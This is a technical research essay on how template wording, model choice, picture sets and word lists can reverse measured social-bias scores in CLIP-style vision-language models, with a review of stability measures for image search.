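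The order of two Level 2 scores doesn't always match the sign of d, because each score has its own denominator. With bare words, the same model gives light-skinned and dark-skinned faces the same Level 2 score of −0.92, but d between them is 0.43. In the race test, the order of the scores matches the sign of d.

The shared lean may have little to do with race, although the single-group result looks like the trustworthy part of the racial bias measurement. With bare words, the same model also places young, old, disabled, non-disabled, light-skinned and dark-skinned people significantly closer to the unpleasant words. These word lists seem to produce the lean for most pictures of people, perhaps because of an offset between the lists that would remain if the pictures were changed. A race test is meant to show how the two groups differ, and that difference reversed.

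The patterns are also less stable than "all five unchanged" suggests, because they depend on a cut-off for statistical significance. Science went from a slight male lean (0.19) to a female one (−0.53), a reversal of a single-group score, but the pattern remained non-directional because neither score is significant. The arts score of −0.80 is just short of significance; elsewhere in the paper, a score of 0.83 from a different model on the same sixteen gender words is significant. The lean of heavy people towards "unpleasant" fell to −0.51, close to a score of 0.46 on lists of 25 words that is not significant elsewhere. Slightly larger movements would have changed the pattern in two of the five tests. Wolfe and colleagues say that the patterns may not always survive a change of prompt.

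All six groups in the three pleasantness tests moved towards "pleasant" with the template, by between 0.17 and 0.53. The tests use the same word lists apart from two unpleasant words, so the template changed the word vector v in essentially the same way in all three. This change barely affected the flower and weight scores but reversed the race score, which is consistent with the algebra, where the effect of a given rotation depends on the pictures.

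### A gap that two decimals cannot show

The Level 3 results for race give the raw cosines:

| Wording | White, pleasant | White, unpleasant | Black, pleasant | Black, unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare words | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Template | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

With bare words, the mean association score is 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02 for White people and 0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02 for Black people, so the gap is 0.00. With the template, each group's score is −0.01 and the gap is again 0.00. The reversal from 1.05 to −1.20 therefore comes from differences too small to show at two decimal places.

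Each printed cosine can be off by up to 0.005. The gap combines four of them, so it could lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02. The printed values are therefore too imprecise to confirm the sign of d with either wording. They only bound the size of the gap.

A much more visible difference is that, with either wording, pictures of White people are about 0.02 closer than pictures of Black people to both the pleasant and the unpleasant words. This difference is at least as large as any gap the rounding could hide, but it cancels in s, so d doesn't include it.

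Small gaps don't reliably predict a reversal, though. In the weight test, the mean scores of thin and heavy people are also equal to two decimals, at −0.01 each with bare words and 0.00 each with the template, yet the test's score barely moved. Whether a score reverses depends on how far g and v are from perpendicular compared with the rotation, and rounded cosines don't show that angle.

A small gap can still cause harm in use, because biases in the cosines carry over to zero-shot labelling, as Wolfe and colleagues note. Suppose White people had a score of −0.020 and Black people −0.024, with one pleasant label, one unpleasant label and a scale factor of 100. The probability of the unpleasant label would be 88% for White people and 92% for Black people. Most of the effect would still come from the lean toward the unpleasant label that both groups share.

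The published effect sizes also contain information about individual pictures. When two groups are of equal size, half of d (with a standard deviation that divides by the number of stimuli) is the correlation between a picture's score and its group. For race, this correlation is about 0.53 with bare words and −0.60 with the template. Two sets of scores that relate to the same grouping in opposite ways cannot agree closely with each other. The highest possible correlation between them is

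0.525 × (−0.60) + √[(1 − 0.525²)(1 − 0.60²)] ≈ 0.37

So a picture's score with bare words predicts its score with the template only weakly at best. The template substantially reordered the twelve pictures, beyond reversing the order of the two group averages. For flowers and insects, the same reasoning (with a minus sign before the root) gives a correlation of *at least* 0.73. A small rotation is enough to reorder the race pictures if their scores were nearly equal to begin with.

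### From one template to templates in general

The experiment shows that changing the template can reverse the direction of a racial bias score in a widely used model, even when the pictures and words stay the same. One example is enough to show this, but it is harder to tell from five tests how often it happens or what about the template causes it.

Wolfe and colleagues test each score against zero, but not the change from one wording to the other. For the gender scores this is a real gap, since a score can go from just significant to just not significant without any convincing change. The right test would take each picture's score with the template minus its score with bare words,

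δ(w) = s_template(w) − s_bare(w)

and ask whether the mean of δ differs between the groups more than it does when one reshuffles the pictures. Nothing in the paper says whether a fall from 0.46 to 0.29 would pass.

For race, the missing test matters less. The two gaps have opposite signs, and each is at least about two standard errors from zero. The change is the sum of their sizes, and its standard error cannot exceed the sum of their standard errors, so the change is also at least about two standard errors from zero. It is probably further, because the same pictures appear in both versions and some of their variation cancels. This reasoning accounts only for which pictures were sampled, with the words held fixed.

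Wolfe and colleagues picked five scores because they were positive and significant with bare words, and all five fell when the wording changed. We would expect some fall from this selection alone, since scores that are high under one wording tend to be lower under another. The selection doesn't explain a drop to −1.20, but it means that one reversal in five is not an estimate of how often templates reverse scores. The rate could well be higher among the other six tests. Two of them have bare-word scores of 0.24 and −0.28, which are so close to zero that a small shift could change their sign, and such a change would mean little.

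The template "a picture that brings to mind" gives the word the form of a caption and also adds the idea of being reminded of something. Either could cause the general drift towards "pleasant". People may use "brings to mind" more often in captions about fond memories than about filth, or CLIP may handle the two lists differently once they are inside a sentence. Grammar looks like a weak explanation, because both lists have a similar number of words that fit the template badly: five adjectives on the pleasant side ("loyal", "gentle", "honest", "lucky", "happy"), and "ugly", "rotten", "pollute" and "kill" on the unpleasant side. A third condition with "a picture of [word]" would have helped to separate form from meaning, but the experiment has only two.

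Other work suggests that form alone can be enough. In CLIP itself, Zhang and colleagues found that classification accuracy varied substantially with the choice of template, even after training on the task. In text-only models, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that edits that barely change the meaning can reverse the measured bias. One bias score went from −0.114 to 0.175 when the template changed from active to passive voice. In a model that fills in blanks, the share of positive traits with a male association was 66.5% for "[target] was [attribute]" and 6.1% for "[target] can be described as [attribute]". Because these text-only models are built differently from CLIP, their results make it plausible that caption form caused the racial reversal but do not establish it.

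### A design that would separate the causes

A stronger experiment would test several wordings on the same pictures and words. It would include the bare word, the original template, a plain caption ("a picture of [word]"), a sentence that is not a caption ("this is the word [word]") and a few paraphrases of "brings to mind", such as "a picture that evokes [word]". If every caption reversed the race score, the likely cause would be the caption form. If only "brings to mind" and its paraphrases reversed it, the likely cause would be their meaning. If the paraphrases disagreed, neither form nor meaning would explain the result well, and the score would depend on details of wording that no researcher could justify in advance.

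The experiment should include tests chosen before anyone had seen their bare-word results and measure uncertainty from more than one source. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses part of this design. It compares face pictures with short phrases about occupations and activities, and it resamples the pictures within each gender and, separately, the phrases. It also swaps the gender labels to estimate how large the associations would look if there were no gender structure. Resampling the pictures and words in the race test would show whether the reversal depends on a few faces or adjectives.

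Templates need the same treatment. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) removes one template at a time to check whether the result keeps the same sign, then resamples the templates to get a confidence interval. Its templates are combinations of an occupation and a source photograph, but the same procedure can be applied directly to prompt wordings. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues used only one template, so the procedure can't be applied there.

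Averaging over templates before looking at them separately would be a mistake. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compared two types of template in BERT, an older language model, on four character traits. Gender bias scores were between 1.58 and 2.49 with the indirect templates and between −0.32 and 0.17 with the direct ones, which did not count as bias. Pooling the templates produced scores between 0.47 and 0.99, a moderate bias that neither type had shown. In the race test, a simple average of 1.05 and −1.20 would be close to zero and would look like no bias.

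It would also help to publish the angle between v and v′, and the gap g · v to four or five decimals. Readers could then tell whether the template turned the word vector a long way or barely turned it in a comparison that was almost tied.

### Newer encoders

Wolfe and colleagues published the comparison in October 2024, but the model they tested belongs to a family that OpenAI described in 2021. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison on SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 family of CLIP-style models, or on recent models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and collects CLIP-style models, so it is unknown whether a current encoder would show the same reversal.

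In the most similar large study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-style models available in August 2024. When the targets were pictures and the attributes were words, the average race score was negative, favouring Black people, as in the template version of the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Ghate and colleagues placed every pleasant and unpleasant word in six templates, such as "This is the word [word]" and "Those are the word [word]", and pooled them. None of these templates contains "brings to mind", so a negative race score evidently doesn't require that phrase. But they didn't test bare words for comparison, and their word lists and most of their models differed from those of Wolfe and colleagues, so we can't attribute the agreement in sign to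 the templates.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) measures gender bias as the tendency to match random images with "men" more often than with "women". For one model size, the earlier SigLIP chose "men" more than 85.5% of the time, which counts as a bias of about 35.5%, and SigLIP 2 reduced this to 7.3%. Because the comparison is between two models, it does not show whether either figure would hold with the words inside a different template. A change of template could more easily reverse a bias closer to zero.

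*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (September 2026) does vary the wording. It used an OpenAI CLIP model and an OpenCLIP model to score 743 artworks by men and women from the Metropolitan Museum with three pairs of value prompts. In both models, the pairs about masterpieces and quality leaned slightly towards male artists, while the pair about influence, "a groundbreaking artwork" against "a decorative craft object", leaned slightly towards female artists. The paper calls this directional stability, but although the direction held across models, it changed with the wording. None of the six results is significant even before correction for multiple tests, and the effect sizes, on a scale from −1 to 1, are all smaller than 0.08. The sign changes are therefore too small to count as a second case of the reversal, and the prompt pairs also differ in concept as much as in phrasing.

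## How far the same scores move when the model, images or word lists change

A template can reverse the sign of d only by changing v, the vector between the two word lists. Different word lists also change v. Different images change g, the vector between the two groups, and a different model changes both v and g. These other changes also reverse race scores, as expected if the scores are close enough to zero for a template to reverse them.

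### The same tests on four CLIP models

Wolfe and colleagues ran eleven tests on four of OpenAI's CLIP models. In the models' names, B and L stand for a base-sized and a large image encoder, and the number right after the letter is the patch width. L14-336 is the model from the template experiment, and L14 has the same design but takes smaller images.

The scores for L14-336 match the bare-word scores in the template experiment, so these tests evidently all used bare words. The attributes are pleasant and unpleasant words unless the table lists others. An asterisk marks a significant score. The last column shows how many pictures Steed and Caliskan had for each group.

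| Targets | B32 | B16 | L14 | L14-336 | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower / insect | 1.89* | 1.84* | 1.88* | 1.88* | 35 |
| Thin / heavy | 1.31* | 1.42* | 1.46* | 1.58* | 10 |
| Male / female (career, family) | 0.50* | 0.36 | 0.43* | 0.46* | 40 |
| Science / arts (male, female) | 1.09* | 0.76* | 0.85* | 0.81* | 21 |
| White / Black | −1.01* | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.05* | 6 |
| Young / old | 1.37* | −0.70 | −1.29* | −1.43* | 6 |
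| Light / dark skin | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 7 |
| Non-disabled / disabled | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.76 | −0.79 | 4 |
| Straight / gay | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 9 |
| Christianity / Judaism | −0.25 | −0.12 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 7 |
| Other / Arab-Muslim | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 10 |

Seven of the eleven scores change sign from one model to another. The race and age scores are significant in both directions. A researcher who chose B32 would report that CLIP favours Black people over White people and the young over the old, while one who chose L14-336 would report the opposite for both. The weight score stays between 1.31 and 1.58 across models.

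OpenAI trained all four models on the same collection of image-text pairs, so differences in training data can't explain these reversals. Even L14 and L14-336, which share a design, have race scores of 0.52 and 1.05.

As in the template experiment, each racial group's own lean is steadier than the comparison between the groups. The Level 2 score runs from −1.15 to −1.27 for White people and from −0.97 to −1.40 for Black people, and all eight scores are significant. Pictures of both groups are closer to the unpleasant words in every model, but which group leans further varies by model.

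### What six pictures per group can show

All three tests with more than 20 pictures per group keep the same sign across the models, while seven of the eight with ten or fewer change sign. Small sets make d noisy, but the sign changes can't be attributed to set size alone, because the small sets also depict different things from the large ones.

Suppose the group labels mean nothing. Over all the ways of splitting N pictures into two equal groups, d then averages zero. Since d is twice the correlation between a picture's score and its group, its standard deviation is

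2 / √(N − 1)

With six pictures per group, N is 12 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so a race score of 0.5 or −0.5 is quite ordinary even if the model doesn't distinguish between the groups.

| Test | Pictures per group | Possible splits | Standard deviation of d by chance | Rough size of d needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 4 | 70 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Race, age | 6 | 924 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
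| Skin tone | 7 | 3,432 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 10 | 184,756 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gender and career | 40 | about 10²³ | 0.23 | 0.4 |

The values in the last column are approximate. They come from an ordinary one-sided t-test and match the asterisks in the table of models. In the race test, a score of 1.01 is significant and 0.52 is not, but in the gender test a score of 0.43 is significant.

The permutation test still works with 12 pictures. It has 924 splits to count, so p can be as low as about 0.001. Steed and Caliskan checked its false positives by randomly regrouping the stimuli of their flower test 1,000 times. They got p-values below 0.1 in 10.3% of cases and below 0.01 in 1.2%, close to the expected 10% and 1%. But the test has little power with so few pictures. In the race test, d must be at least about 1 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a real but moderate difference,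 and a significant score is likely to overstate the difference. Steed and Caliskan attribute their own null results mainly to small samples and warn that a null result does not show that a model is unbiased.

A permutation test also cannot show that six photographs represent a race. Wolfe and colleagues state that a group needs at least eight stimuli to represent a concept adequately, but five of their eleven picture tests have fewer.

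If the four race scores were only noise, drawn independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.60, the highest and lowest would be about 1.2 apart on average. The actual gap is 2.06. Chance would produce a gap at least that large a little less than one time in ten, so the scores are weak evidence that any of these models has a consistent racial preference. The age scores span 2.80, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because the models all scored the same pictures and their errors are probably related.

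### The same groups in different pictures

Steed and Caliskan found that a race bias score changed sign in tests that used no text. iGPT, a model trained on unlabelled images, scored −0.62 with six pictures per group and 1.16 with 40. Both tests used the same 55 pleasant and 55 unpleasant pictures. The six pictures came from the human test and the 40 from image searches, with equal numbers of men and women, so the two sets differed in more than size.

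The two results conflict less than their opposite signs suggest. The score of −0.62, from a set of 12 pictures, is about one standard deviation from zero, while the score of 1.16, from a set of 80, is about five standard deviations from zero. The smaller set gives only weak evidence about the model in either direction, and the result from the larger set agrees with the human test.

Weight scores were similar across OpenAI's four CLIP models, but they may not be similar in models that other people have trained in other ways. In the same study, iGPT scored 1.67 for weight and SimCLRv2 scored −0.30, although both were trained without labels or captions and tested on the same ten pictures per group.

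### Smiles, lighting and individual faces

Whether six pictures are enough depends on how much pictures of the same group differ. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured this for B32 with 18,000 synthetic faces. Other researchers had used an image generator to make 100 starting faces and turn each into six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (Asian, Black and White). The six were as alike as possible in everything else. Each person appeared in versions that differed in age, expression, lighting and head position.

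Hausladen and colleagues compared the faces with adjectives that psychologists use to describe first impressions, such as "friendly", "competent" and "dishonest". They placed the adjectives in four templates and averaged the results. To compare the features, they drew pairs of faces that differed in only one feature and recorded how much the similarity score changed, ignoring direction. They did this 1,000 times for each feature and each of eight sets of adjectives.

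Smiling moved the scores more than age did, and lighting moved them about as much as age. Changing the individual while keeping race, gender and everything else the same moved the scores the most, more than changing the race or gender of one individual. Scores vary so much within a group that the average of six faces depends heavily on which faces are used.

The ranking of features depends partly on the size of the change made to each one, since a broader smile and ten more years of age have no common unit. Lighting should also affect d less than these figures suggest. It raised or lowered the similarities to positive and negative adjectives together, with a correlation of 0.93, and subtracting one from the other mostly cancels a shared change. Smiling made faces more similar to positive adjectives and less similar to negative ones, so its effect does not cancel in this way.

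A change of expression can reverse a comparison between groups. Of all six groups, Black women had the lowest similarity to the competence adjectives when the faces smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. The model, the wording and the underlying faces were the same in both cases. If one group smiles more in the photographs used for a bias test, the measured differences between groups will partly reflect smiling.

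In two large collections of real photographs, with 38,744 and 14,630 usable faces, the groups overlapped more than in the synthetic faces. Some patterns from the synthetic faces, such as Black women scoring lowest for warmth in middle age, were no longer apparent. Hausladen and colleagues attribute this to expression, lighting and pose, which were uncontrolled in the photographs. That is plausible given the size of their effects, but the image generator may also have left traces in the synthetic faces that vary with age or race. Human raters confirmed that the edits changed the intended features, though raters may not notice everything that affects an embedding.

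### Bias on guitars and bias overall

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, asked whether models that are less biased on a whole collection of photographs are also less biased on parts of it. They used 29 CLIP-style models and a different measure, based on how often a model ranks a photograph's correct caption among its top five. If r is this rate for one group, p is the group's share of the sum of the rates, and q is an equal share, then

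bias = Σ over groups of p · log(p / q)

If a model succeeds on 60% of pictures of men and 50% of pictures of women, its bias is about 0.004. Swapping the two rates gives the same value, because this measure shows how large the bias is but not which group it favors. The score therefore cannot change sign, but it can still change which model looks worse.

Ramos and colleagues clustered 4,614 photographs of people by their embeddings and found five subsets on which the models' clusters agreed. They then compared the ranking of the models on each subset with their ranking on the whole collection:

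| Subset | Rank correlation, gender bias | Rank correlation, skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs are significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the subsets can have as few as about 100 pictures, and splitting them by gender leaves fewer in each group. The correlations alone can't distinguish noise from real differences between kinds of photograph. Either way, a ranking of models on one collection is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

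The rankings were no better at predicting the models' bias after further training. Ramos and colleagues used the 29 models as the visual part of systems that answer questions about images or write captions. They correlated bias before and after this training in 28 combinations of measure, task and attribute, and found no consistent pattern. They attribute this to fitting different CLIP models to the same fixed language model, which makes their embeddings more alike.

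### Different words for pleasant and unpleasant

Changing the word list reverses scores most clearly in text-only models. Wolfe and colleagues tested the same 16 European American and 16 African American names against two sets of pleasant and unpleasant words, one with 25 of each and one with eight of each. In GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, d was −0.66 with the long lists and 1.08 with the short ones. Both scores were significant, and both tests put each word in the same sentence, "This is [word]".

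The average cosines in GPT-2 Medium's race tests were all about 0.99, so its vectors point in almost the same direction and the scores depend on tiny differences. In GPT-2 XL, where the average cosines were between 0.21 and 0.25, the score was 0.64 with the long word lists and 0.65 with the short ones.

Changing the word lists can also reverse one group's lean without reversing the comparison between groups. In an older set of word vectors, d for the same names was 1.49 with the long lists and 1.28 with the short ones. But the African American names went from leaning towards "unpleasant" (−0.39) to leaning towards "pleasant" (0.63), though neither lean is significant. For the race pictures in CLIP, the leans are steady but the comparison reverses. A single group's direction is therefore not always safer to report than the comparison.

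For CLIP-style models, the best evidence on word lists comes from Ghate and colleagues, who replaced the attribute words and pictures in their 26 tests on 131 models. The new lists contained the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant entries in a dictionary of human ratings, and the new pictures came from a set of 900 that 822 people had rated. The variance of the scores fell by only 4.8%, from 0.62 to 0.59, although it fell by 34% in the tests that used only text. The share of scores that reached at least 0.2 in the human-like direction rose from 67.9% to 70.2%. The average scores mostly kept the same direction, but many individual models could still have reversed, because reversals in opposite directions cancel in an average.

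The six sentence templates stayed the same throughout, so the comparison does not show what a change of template would do.

### The pattern across 131 models

With the new stimuli, 78.86% of the 3,406 scores were in the direction found in humans. Part of this agreement comes from the eight of the 26 tests that aren't about people. These compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and almost every model matches the human direction on them. If every score on those eight tests matched, just under 70% of the scores for race, gender and age would match, compared with 50% by chance.

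| Test | Mean d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument / weapon | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flower / insect | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Gender (women more pleasant) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Race (White more pleasant) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Age (young more pleasant) | 0.01 | 0.74 |

For all three kinds of social group, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so positive and negative scores are both common. The spread includes differences between pictures and text as well as between models. For age, the near-zero mean combines opposite results for text and pictures. Young people's names were closer to pleasantness than old people's names, but pictures of old people were closer than pictures of young people.

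Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a model predict its scores. Training data was the strongest predictor, while architecture and the number of parameters had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality scored 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers replaced people's names with a generic marker. Models trained on seven other families of datasets, including OpenAI's, scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher than the CC12M models, so these families hardly differed from one another.

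This is compatible with the results for OpenAI's four models, whose race scores reversed although their training data was the same, because the regression estimates one average effect of each dataset and each architecture over all the tests, from flowers to age. Between B32 and L14-336, the race score rises by 2.06 and the age score falls by 2.80, changes that would largely cancel in an average. The regression allowed the effect of model size to vary between tests, but it hardly varied. Larger models in general do not seem to favour White people more, so the steady rise in OpenAI's race scores is probably specific to those four models or to the 12 pictures.

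In the regression, "higher bias" also means a more positive d rather than a d further from zero, so a dataset that moved a race score from −1 to 0 would count as increasing bias.

### Wording compared with the other choices

Five tests allow a direct comparison between the effect of wording and the effect of changing the model. The table shows how far the prompt "a picture that brings to mind" moved each score on L14-336, next to the largest difference between any two of OpenAI's four models with bare words.

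| Test | Change with the template | Largest difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Flower / insect | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Thin / heavy | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Male / female (career, family) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Science / arts (male, female) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| White / Black | 2.25 | 2.06 |

The two columns show that changing one template mattered about as much as switching between the two models that disagreed most, and that the score most sensitive to wording was also the most sensitive to the model. We would expect this if reversals are caused mainly by near-ties between the groups and not by anything peculiar to templates.

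The flower and insect score is far from zero and holds up when the wording or CLIP model changes. Tests with other words and pictures also give large positive averages. Because its d of 1.88 is close to the maximum of 2, a moderate change in the underlying similarities would barely change it. The weight score is stable across wordings and across OpenAI's CLIP models, but all of that evidence comes from the same 20 pictures. The scores for the two gender stereotypes keep their direction but are small enough to lose statistical significance. The race score is unstable under every kind of change tested so far. The age score reverses direction between models and between pictures and names. Wolfe and colleagues did not test it with a template, so its sensitivity to wording is unknown.

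Wording is therefore one of several changes that can move the scores, but it raises a problem of interpretation that changing the model does not. B32 and L14-336 are different systems and may really have different biases, so opposite scores could be correct for both. Two templates on L14-336 are meant to measure the same bias in the same system. If they give opposite signs, either at least one of the scores does not measure what the researcher intended, or "the racial bias of the model" is too vague to have a single sign.

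## Evidence from image search and zero-shot labelling

People who use a CLIP-style model see search results and labels rather than effect sizes. Neither image search nor zero-shot labelling subtracts one group's average from another's, as the effect size d does, so a prompt wording that reverses the sign of d may affect search results and labels differently or hardly at all.

### Rewording a search query

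*PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much CLIP's search results change when a query is paraphrased. It used Social Counterfactuals, a collection of synthetic images with captions such as "A photo of a young female academic". The captions come in sets that differ only in their demographic terms.

They reworded the captions in three ways. First, they had Llama 3.1 paraphrase each whole caption twice and told it to add nothing and leave nothing out. Second, they changed only the opening words, using "an image of", "a photo of", "a picture of" or no opening at all. Third, they had GPT-5 supply a synonym for each demographic term, then replaced the first term, the second or both.

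The paper compares the results of every pair of wordings with two measures:

local stability = mean over pairs of |R_k(qᵢ) ∩ R_k(qⱼ)| / k

global stability = mean over pairs of ρ(R(qᵢ), R(qⱼ))

R(q) is the ranked list of images for query q, and R_k(q) contains its first k images. Local stability is the share of the top k images that two wordings have in common. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

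| Change to the query | Top 100 shared, all queries | Female queries | Male queries | Rank correlation, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An image of" to "a picture of" | 89.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 0.024 |
| "An image of" to no opening | 78.5% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.023 |
| First demographic term | 69.9% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 0.021 |
| Second demographic term | 73.9% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 0.025 |
| Both demographic terms | 63.1% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 0.023 |
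| Whole caption (first paraphrase) | 64.2% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 0.030 |

Dropping the prompt's opening replaced about twice as many of the top 100 results as changing "image" to "picture" did. Dropping the opening also matters most for the comparison with bare words.

The differences between male and female queries are small. The largest, about 3.5 points, appear when the demographic terms are replaced with synonyms, and the choice of synonyms could explain them. If GPT-5 found a closer synonym for "female" than for "male", female queries would look more stable even if CLIP treated both alike. Schlegel and colleagues write that female queries also overlap slightly more when the opening changes, but in their table male queries overlap slightly more when "image" becomes "picture".

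### A rank correlation that does not fit

The last column of the table is puzzling because two wordings that share 89 of their top 100 results have a rank correlation of only 0.024 over the whole list. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the top results are fairly stable while the full ranking is highly unstable.

That combination is arithmetically possible. Suppose two wordings agree on which images make up the top 1,000 of 170,832, the number of items in the paper's table, and put the rest in unrelated orders. With f as the share of images in the top group, the correlation is

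ρ = 3f(1 − f) ≈ 0.017

which is close to the reported values. But it is hard to see how CLIP would produce such rankings. If two queries have nearly the same embedding, every image has nearly the same similarity to both, including the images far down the list. The two wordings "an image of" and "a picture of" share 92.5% of their top 1,000 results. If the similarities followed a joint bell curve, that much overlap would require a correlation above 0.99.

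The correlations also do not track the size of the change. Paraphrasing the whole caption gives a correlation of 0.030, higher than the 0.024 for swapping a single word in the opening, even though the paraphrase changes the top results far more.

A simple programming error would explain all of this. Spearman's correlation should compare each image's position in one ranking with its position in the other, but the formula in the paper applies ρ to the ranked lists themselves. If the code followed this formula literally, it would have compared the ID numbers of the images that shared a position. Suppose one query ranks five images in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and its paraphrase ranks them 4, 1, 3, 2, 5. No image moves more than one place, and the correct correlation is 0.8, but correlating the two lists of ID numbers gives 0.

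The notation may only be shorthand for the correct calculation, but the paper does not link to code or name the version of CLIP, so someone would have to rerun the experiment to find out. Until then, the correlations are unusable, though the overlap figures can still be used.

An independent test suggests that rankings change gradually with wording. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, reworded 190 queries from a video-search competition and used seven models to rank about a million video frames. Rankings changed more when the rewording moved the query further in embedding space. The overlap between results for the original and reworded queries also increased as more of each list was compared, although it must reach 100% once the lists include the whole collection.

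Tran and Rossetto's results are less reassuring about paraphrases than those of Schlegel and colleagues. Using synonyms or paraphrasing a query left very little overlap with the original results, and even adding a full stop changed them. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords also changed the ranking considerably, while shuffling those words had less effect. One model with a large language model as its text encoder was somewhat more robust to paraphrases but did poorly on queries reduced to keywords.

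### Why stable results can coexist with a reversed score

These overlap figures don't conflict with the race score that changed sign under "a picture that brings to mind", because the queries in Social Counterfactuals name the group. A search for "a young female academic" should return women whatever the prompt's opening words, so it can't show whether the model would favour women or men when the user doesn't specify gender.

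Overlap also doesn't measure who is in the pictures. Suppose a search returns pictures of 55 men and 45 women, and a new wording replaces 11 of the men with 11 women. The two sets of results overlap by 89%, but men have gone from a majority of 55 to a minority of 44.

The overlap does limit how much a group's share can change: when two wordings share 89% of their results, the difference can't exceed 11 points. If 70% of the results for one wording showed men, men would still be the majority under the other. With no opening, the limit is about 21 points, so men could lose that majority. These limits use average overlaps, and the overlap for a single query may be much lower.

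A direct test would search a balanced collection with neutral queries, such as "a photo of a doctor", repeat each search with several templates, and report each group's share of the results for each template. Researchers already have measures for this. For gender, Bias@K is the difference between the numbers of men and women in the top K results, divided by their total. Skew@K compares a group's share with the share it ought to have:

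Skew@K = log(actual share / desired share)

MaxSkew@K is the largest skew of any group. Unlike Bias@K, it doesn't show whether a new template has reversed the direction of the bias. If a search returns 60 men and 40 women, Bias@K is 0.2 and MaxSkew@K is log(1.2), or about 0.18. If a new template changes the result to 40 men and 60 women, Bias@K becomes −0.2, but MaxSkew@K is still about 0.18. A third measure, NDKL, is the distance between the ranking and a fair distribution, so it doesn't record the direction either.

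### What neutral queries have found

Most studies of neutral queries use a single wording. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) took captions from photo collections, removed or replaced the gendered words, and used the edited captions as search queries. On one collection, CLIP's Bias@K was 0.26, which *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises as about 6.4 men in every 10 results. Some of that imbalance could come from the collection, if it contains more pictures of men.

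*VisoGender* (2023) removes this problem by giving the model equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. With captions such as "the doctor and their patient", CLIP's average Bias@10 was 0.16, equivalent to 58 men and 42 women in every 100 results. But the standard deviation across occupations was 0.22, so for some occupations CLIP returned more women than men. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When CLIP had to match "his" or "her" in a caption to the picture, it was more accurate for women, by 27 points on pictures of two people.

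In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader search with 374 words on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and examined the top 100 photographs for each word. In one OpenCLIP model, more than half of the photographs for "a photo of a homemaker" were of Indian women. An imbalance this large would probably remain after a modest change of wording.

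Hamidieh and colleagues report that gender bias was strongest for occupations, but this comparison between kinds of words is less reliable because they used a different template for each kind. They put adjectives into "a photo of a [word] person" and nouns, including occupations, into "a photo of a [word]". The absence of "person" from the noun template could account for part of the difference.

Other studies use several wordings but combine them. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) averages the embeddings of different openings before searching, so its results cannot show the effect of any single opening. Ramos and colleagues average MaxSkew over several text descriptions.

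*VisoGender* includes a rerun with the captions in a different order, but *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) comes closest to the test described above. It varied the templates slightly and computed both an association score and measures of search results on two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace. On each collection, small changes in syntax produced both positive and negative association scores. Along with the race score, this is a second case of template changes reversing an association score in CLIP-style models. The scores also differed in sign between the two collections.

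MaxSkew and NDKL, by contrast, were consistent across templates, so the paper adopts them. It suggests that the association test fails because it was designed for single words, not long prompts. But MaxSkew and NDKL do not show which group is favoured, so their consistency shows only that the results stayed about equally unbalanced. The favoured group may have changed between templates. The paper also notes that its association test and its searches use different texts, so their results are not directly comparable.

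The two measures remain standard. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses them to test whether a correction has made CLIP fairer. Anyone with the underlying search results could count how many belong to each group for each template, but no study appears to have published those counts for neutral queries.

### The other labels are part of the wording

In zero-shot labelling, the wording includes every candidate label. A photograph gets the label "thief" only if no other label on the list matches it better, so the result also depends on the alternatives.

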